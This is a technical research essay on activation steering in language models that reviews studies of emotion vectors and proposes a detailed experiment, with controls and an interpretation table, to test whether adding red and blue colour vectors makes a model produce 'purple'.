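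Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, made vectors for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion, on 100 topics. The researchers averaged the model's activations on each emotion's stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text.

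Similar emotions, such as fear and anxiety, had similar vectors, while joy and sadness had a negative similarity. With 171 vectors of equal length, centring alone would give an average similarity of only −0.006, so it can't explain a strong opposition. The main direction of variation correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.81, and the next correlated with ratings of arousal at 0.66.

These two directions account for 26 and 15 per cent of the variance, or 41 per cent together. If emotions lay on a circle in this plane and the rest of each vector were unique to its emotion, no sum of two emotion vectors would be closest to the vector for the emotion between them. For that to happen, the plane would have to account for at least two thirds of the variance, whatever the angle between the emotions. Closely related emotions probably share more than these two dimensions, so the sum of two neighbouring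 emotions could still be closest to the one between them.

Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model with emotion vectors while it considered certain activities. The "blissful" vector raised its preference for those activities by 212 points on an Elo scale, the kind used to rate chess players, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. They used one emotion vector per trial, so these results don't show the effect of a blend.

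Ordinary text offers some indirect evidence, because prompts about complicated situations such as betrayal activated several emotion vectors together. This could mean that the model represents a mixture, but it could also happen because vectors for similar emotions overlap, so activating one partly activates the others. When a text described two people with different emotions, each emotion's vector became active again where the text mentioned that person. The model can therefore represent a joint concept by keeping the emotions at different positions in the text, without adding their vectors at a single position.

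In speech synthesis, *CoCoEmo* (2026) and *A Geometric Perspective on Composable Emotion Steering in Text-to-Speech Models* (2026) build mixed emotions from weighted sums of single-emotion vectors. The second paper makes the weights add up to 1 and rescales the steered activation to its original length, which prevents a mixture from overshooting.

Results from another speech model show how such a sum could go wrong. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) compares emotion vectors computed from five speakers with vectors computed from five others. The two angry vectors had a similarity of 0.65, barely more than the 0.60 between angry and surprised. The two happy vectors had a similarity of 0.60, against 0.59 between happy and surprised. The researchers use this overlap to explain why steering towards some emotions missed its target. Sad was much more distinct, as the similarity between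 its two vectors was 0.58 higher than that between sad and the next closest emotion.

The cosine rule predicts that if angry and happy have a similarity below 0.54 in this model, their sum, built from one half of the speakers, will be closer to the other half's surprised vector than to its angry or happy vector. Surprise isn't generally considered a mixture of anger and happiness, but all three are high-arousal emotions, and their common component could be enough to produce this result.

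The shape of the emotion family could have a similar effect. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes emotions in language models as lying along a parabola, with neutral at the bottom and positive and negative emotions on the two arms. If neutral is at (0, 0), joy at (1, 1) and anger at (−1, 1), the average of joy and anger is (0, 1), which is off the curve. Their sum is (0, 2), because the positive and negative parts cancel and the component common to both emotions doubles.

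## How to test whether red and blue make purple

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have added a red vector and a blue vector inside a text-only language model and reported what the model wrote. Three similar studies blend words at the input instead of steering the model's activations partway through, and none blends just red and blue.

### The closest experiments

*The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models* (Backour, 2026) mixed the stored vectors for three words with obvious colours, such as "blood", "grass" and "sky". The first word had a weight of one half and the others a quarter each. The mixture replaced a word in a prompt that asked for that word's colour. A model that kept these proportions would give "red" a probability of 50 per cent, and "green" and "blue" 25 per cent each. Averaged over six sets of words and ten wordings of the question,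 the probability of "red" was 99.5 per cent.

Backour then tried 325 proportions in two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it. Nearly every mixture produced one almost pure colour, with narrow boundaries between the colours.

To see where the proportions were lost, Backour measured how far each mixture's activation lay along the line between the activations for two unmixed words. If h(w) is the activation for a mixture with weight w on the first word, the recovered weight is

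(h(w) − h(0))·(h(1) − h(0)) / |h(1) − h(0)|²

A score of 1 means that the recovered weight always equals w, and 0 means that it jumps from one word to the other as w passes the halfway point. On 1,000 pairs of words for colours, sizes, temperatures and other properties, Qwen3.5-4B's score fell from 1 at the input to 0.51 a quarter of the way through the layers and 0.33 at the end. Untrained copies of the same model ended at 0.73. The largest Qwen model, with 27 billion parameters, ended at 0.13. So training pushes the recovered weight towards one of the two words, and the effect is stronger in larger models.

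These results favour "one or the other" over purple, but Backour's measurements could not have detected an intermediate colour. The maps of the 325 mixtures show only the probabilities of "red", "green" and "blue", and for the 1,000 pairs Backour compared only the two expected answers. The recovered weight has the same limitation, because an activation for purple equally far from red and blue would give ½, as a preserved mixture would. In addition, most of the loss in Qwen3.5-4B happened in the early layers, which a vector added later would bypass.

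*Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) blended the input vectors for "apples" and "bananas" and found that the model gave the colour as green, rather than the red it gave for apples or the yellow it gave for bananas. The hue between red and yellow is orange, so this is not colour mixing. A likelier explanation is that apples and unripe bananas can both be green.

*Mapping the semantic void II*, an informal study of GPT-J, moved in steps between the input vectors for pairs of words and asked the model to define each point. The definitions usually switched abruptly about halfway. Between "radio" and "laundry", for instance, they changed from broadcasting to "a place where people go to buy or sell things" and then to washing. Purple was the only colour among the ten words in the study.

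### Vectors, prompts and strengths

The direct test proposed here needs only an open model and a few hundred sentences, but nobody has reported running it. Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma-2-9B would be a good choice because Loyola and colleagues have already studied how both arrange colour descriptions.

The researchers would first make a vector for each of the eleven basic colour terms, because other colour names bring in unrelated concepts. *NumColor* (2026), a paper on controlling colours in image generators, gives the examples of "salmon", which evokes fish, and "chocolate", which evokes food. The researchers would put each colour into the same sentences, such as "She wore a ___ scarf", and average the activations at the word after the colour. They would then subtract the average over all eleven colours. This removes the effect of the scarf and other objects, because every colour appears with the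 same ones.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* took the activation at the end of "Tell me about" plus a concept word, and subtracted a different baseline, the average for 100 unrelated nouns. Colour vectors made this way would keep what colours have in common, so testing them too would show how much the result depends on centring.

Computing two red vectors from separate halves of the sentences would show how much of each vector is noise. If the two had a similarity of only 0.8, there would be no reason to expect the sum of red and blue to match purple more closely than that.

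Tests of single colours should determine the layer and strength. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how much a vector changes the probability of its target word. In Llama-8B, a vector for a continent raised that probability by up to 0.77, while vectors for concepts related to odd and even numbers typically raised it by less than 0.01. If the purple vector can't make a model write "purple" at some layer, it is uninformative that red plus blue also fails there.

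However, the layer with the strongest effect may be too late to show how the model processes the vector. The same study recommends layer 24 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B for one family of concepts, which leaves few later layers to observe. The test should therefore include the earliest layer at which all the single-colour vectors work.

Strength is easiest to compare relative to N, the average length of an activation. Following *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026), the edit would be

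h′ = h + cN(r + b) / |r + b|

with weak, intermediate and strong values of c. The ratio of red to blue should vary too. *Creative Collision* (2026), which steered a model between the film directors Steven Spielberg and Martin Scorsese, combined five mixing ratios with four strengths. If the boundaries are as narrow as those Backour found, five ratios could miss purple altogether, so the test needs small steps around the midpoint.

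"The paint on the door was" is a reasonable prompt, but the model might continue with "peeling" instead of a colour, and the word "paint" may activate what it has learned about mixing colours. The researchers should use dozens of prompts, including some about scarves, cars and coloured lights.

They would record the probabilities of all eleven colour words and of close alternatives such as "violet" and "magenta". They would also generate full continuations and ask raters who don't know which vectors were used to sort them into the five outcomes. A multiple-choice version, with its answers in random order, could adapt the format that Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used. They would have to split that format's single option for "both concepts" into one for purple and one for red and blue together.

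### Pairs that separate the explanations

Red and blue alone can't distinguish a hue circle from a remembered rule about paint, because both predict purple. Other pairs can.

| Pair | Flat hue circle | Paint rule | Separate directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and yellow | Orange | Orange | Red, yellow or both |
| Red and blue | Purple | Purple | Red, blue or both |
| Red and green | Yellow | Brown | Red, green or both |
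| Blue and yellow | No hue, or grey | Green | Blue, yellow or both |

Red and yellow are the easy case. If even they never produce "orange", the method probably can't detect intermediate colours.

The paint rules come from what people write rather than from careful measurement. In *Mixing Paint*, Messick (2024) calls them a simple model that people learn in childhood. Messick mixed 120 pairs of real paints to look for a more accurate formula. A language model has probably read the simple rules far more often than a more accurate formula.

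Adding blue and yellow could give green even if the model doesn't use the paint rule. On a flat circle, the two colours cancel only if they are exactly opposite. Savietto and colleagues found that the greens bunch together in vision-language models. If this also happens in a text-only model, yellow and blue may be less than 180 degrees apart on the green side, and their sum would point to green. The researchers should measure this angle before looking at the output.

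Varying the prompt would help, because blue and yellow make green when mixed as paint but white when mixed as light. If adding the blue and yellow vectors produces "green" in prompts about paint and "white" in prompts about light, the model is probably using learned information about color mixing.

### Geometry or a remembered fact

Language models learn that red and blue make purple from many statements in their training data. GPT-J, for example, defined "purple" as "a color that is a mixture of red and blue" in *Mapping the semantic void II*. If steering activates both colours, later layers could use this fact to produce "purple", even if purple is far from the midpoint of red and blue in the model's activations.

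The two explanations predict different activations at the layer where the researchers add the vectors. Let d be the difference between the steered and unsteered activations at some layer, and let r, b and p be that layer's own vectors for red, blue and purple, each with length 1. Purple's lead is

d·p − ½(d·r + d·b)

At the layer where the researchers add r + b at a strength of 1, d is r + b, and the lead equals the left side of the cosine rule minus the right. The lead starts at +0.5 if the colours lie on a flat circle with red and blue 120 degrees apart, and at −1.1 if all eleven colours are equally far apart. In a model that retrieves the fact that red and blue make purple, the lead could start negative and become positive some layers later.

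The researchers could then check whether purple appears where the model normally recalls that red and blue make purple. They would run an unsteered prompt such as "Mixing red and blue paint gives" and find the layers whose MLPs contribute most to "purple". In the steered run, they would replace the output of those MLPs with their output from an unsteered run. If "purple" disappears, those MLPs were necessary. But they might be necessary for naming purple however the concept arose, so the researchers should also try the same edit with the purple vector alone. Recall is the better explanation only if "purple" still appears in that test.

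A simpler check is to add a false rule to the prompt, such as a sentence saying that red and blue paint make green in a particular workshop. If the model relies on such facts, adding the two vectors should then shift its answer from "purple" to "green". Mentioning green also makes that answer more likely, so the shift should be larger than it is with the red vector alone.

The model could also represent purple in its middle layers without writing "purple", so the word's absence from the output is not enough to show that the model never represented it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and asked whether it had detected them. Its default answer was no. But the logit lens, which converts an intermediate activation into word scores as if it came from the last layer, revealed signs of detection that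 weakened in the final layers. A different prompt raised the detection rate from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent.

### Controls

Random vectors of the same length would show what any disturbance of that size does. They are a weak control on their own because activations hardly vary along most random directions. Vectors computed after shuffling the colour labels among the sentences would be a more realistic control.

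Researchers could also add the red vector to one for an unrelated concept, such as Tuesday, to see how much adding any second vector weakens "red". If this combination made "purple" as likely as red plus blue did, the blue vector would not be responsible for "purple".

Some pairs of words are associated with "purple" but don't name colors. Emperors traditionally wore purple, and English has the phrase "purple prose", so adding vectors for "emperor" and "prose" could make "purple" more likely. "Republican" and "Democrat" are a closer parallel, because in American politics red stands for Republicans, blue for Democrats and purple for evenly divided states. If adding their vectors produces "purple" in a sentence about a door, shared word associations could also explain the result for red and blue.

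The sum of the red and blue vectors can also be compared with two averages of natural activations, one recorded after "purple" and the other after "red and blue". In "a red and blue scarf", blue is closer to where researchers record the activation, which could tilt the second average towards blue. Half of the sentences should therefore say "blue and red". If the sum is much closer to the "red and blue" average than to the "purple" average, it represents a joint concept.

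Finally, the researchers should test all 55 pairs of the eleven colours. If most pairs make "purple" somewhat more likely, the same effect from red and blue is weak evidence that those two combine to make purple. They should also choose the layer and strength before testing any pair, since trying enough settings would probably find one that produces "purple" by chance.

### Whether a different red vector would give a different result

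A vector that makes a model write "purple" isn't necessarily the vector the model itself uses for purple. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain this with a matrix J that converts a small change in an activation into the resulting change in the logits. If v₀ is a change with no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv

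The vectors v and v + v₀ therefore have the same effect on the output, at least for small changes, although they may point in very different directions.

This could make the cosine rule give the wrong answer. In the earlier example where a hue circle accounted for half of each vector's squared length, the sum of red and blue was closer to red and to blue than to purple. If the other half had no effect on the output, the model would write "purple" even though the sum failed the rule, because the sum points exactly to purple on the circle. Researchers could check for this by adding the sum in one run and the purple vector in another, then comparing how each changes the activations a few layers later.

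Venkatesh and Kurapath tested steering vectors for five traits, including formality and politeness, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Adding random perpendicular vectors to the steering vectors changed classifiers' ratings of the text by only about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Vectors from two extraction methods also had similar effects, even though their cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. Similar ratings could also mean that neither vector had much effect.

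The next-word logits give reason to doubt that such vectors are fully equivalent. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector changed the logits 54 to 105 per cent as much as the steering vector had. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that this change was 27 to 53 per cent smaller than the change from replacing the steering vector with a random one. But replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length moves the activation √2 times as far as adding the perpendicular one does. The change would therefore be 29 per cent smaller even if the model responded equally to every direction, and for Qwen it was 27 to 33 per cent smaller. The ratings evidently did not reflect some of the changes in the logits, which is another reason to score both next-word probabilities and full texts.

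Savietto and colleagues found that centroids and probes can differ greatly in how well they steer colour, so a result from one method could reflect the method more than the model. Researchers should therefore repeat the whole colour test with vectors from centroids, linear probes and sparse autoencoders.

Results also vary between prompts. Braun (2026) found that steering vectors can work on average but be unreliable for individual inputs, and that they are more reliable when the activation differences used to compute them point in similar directions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) offers a geometric explanation in which the best steering direction runs from an input's current activation to one that expresses the target concept, so it differs between inputs. A vector averaged over many examples deviates from this best direction, and whether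 that matters depends on the direction of the deviation.

Averages over prompts could therefore be misleading. If the sum produced "red" in every sentence about cars and "blue" in every sentence about scarves, the average would look like an even split, even though each prompt produced only one of the two words. The researchers should report results for each prompt as well as the average.

### Separating angle from length

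Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) separated these effects for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Linear probes detected these properties almost as well when every activation had the same length, but performed near chance when given only the lengths.

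Length did affect fluency. To control it, Aparin and Gaintseva replaced each activation h with

h′ = β|h|(γs + √(1 − γ²)·u)

Here s is the unit vector in the steering direction, and u is the unit vector along the part of h perpendicular to s. The number γ is the cosine similarity between h′ and s, and β is the length of h′ divided by the length of h. At γ = 0.7, increasing the length by 20 per cent reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8, while the effect on the steered property changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

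For red and blue, s would be the direction of r + b. Using the same γ for the sum, for purple and for each single colour would make every edit turn the activation to the same angle. This matters more in Gemma, where activation lengths varied much more between texts than in Llama or Qwen, so adding a fixed vector turns some activations much further than others.

Matching the angle still weakens the individual colours. With eleven equally spaced colours, the sum has a similarity of 0.67 with red, so at γ = 0.3 it would add only about 0.2 in the red direction, while the red vector alone would add 0.3. The researchers should therefore also try γ = 0.45, which restores each colour to its full strength. If purple appears at only one setting, the strength of the individual colours may be the reason. Aparin and Gaintseva steered only at layers three quarters of the way through each model and did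 not study colours, so these settings are starting points.

### What each result would support

The table assumes that the single-colour vectors work. "Lead" means purple's lead over red and blue, as defined above.

| Result for red plus blue | Further evidence | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "Purple", with a positive lead from the start | Red and yellow give "orange"; prompts about paint and light give similar results | Purple lies between red and blue in the model's activations |
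| "Purple", with a lead that starts negative and turns positive later | Blocking recall removes "purple", except when the purple vector is added alone | The model recalls a fact about mixing |
| "Purple", with a negative lead at the start | The sum and the purple vector change the next few layers in the same way | The parts of the vectors that affect the output do combine into purple |
| "Purple" becomes more likely | "Emperor" plus "prose" has a similar effect | Shared word associations |
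| Both colours in the same text | The sum is closest to the average activation after "red and blue" | A joint concept |
| "Red" in some samples and "blue" in others | Both words have substantial probability in the same prompt | Alternation |
| Always "red" or always "blue" for a given prompt | The answer switches abruptly as the ratio changes | One colour suppresses the other |
| More talk of colour, but no particular hue | The effect disappears after centring | The sum mainly represents colour in general |
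| Repetition or gibberish | Random vectors of the same length do the same | The steering is too strong |
| Different answers with different extraction methods | Each method's single-colour vectors still work | No conclusion about how the model arranges colours |
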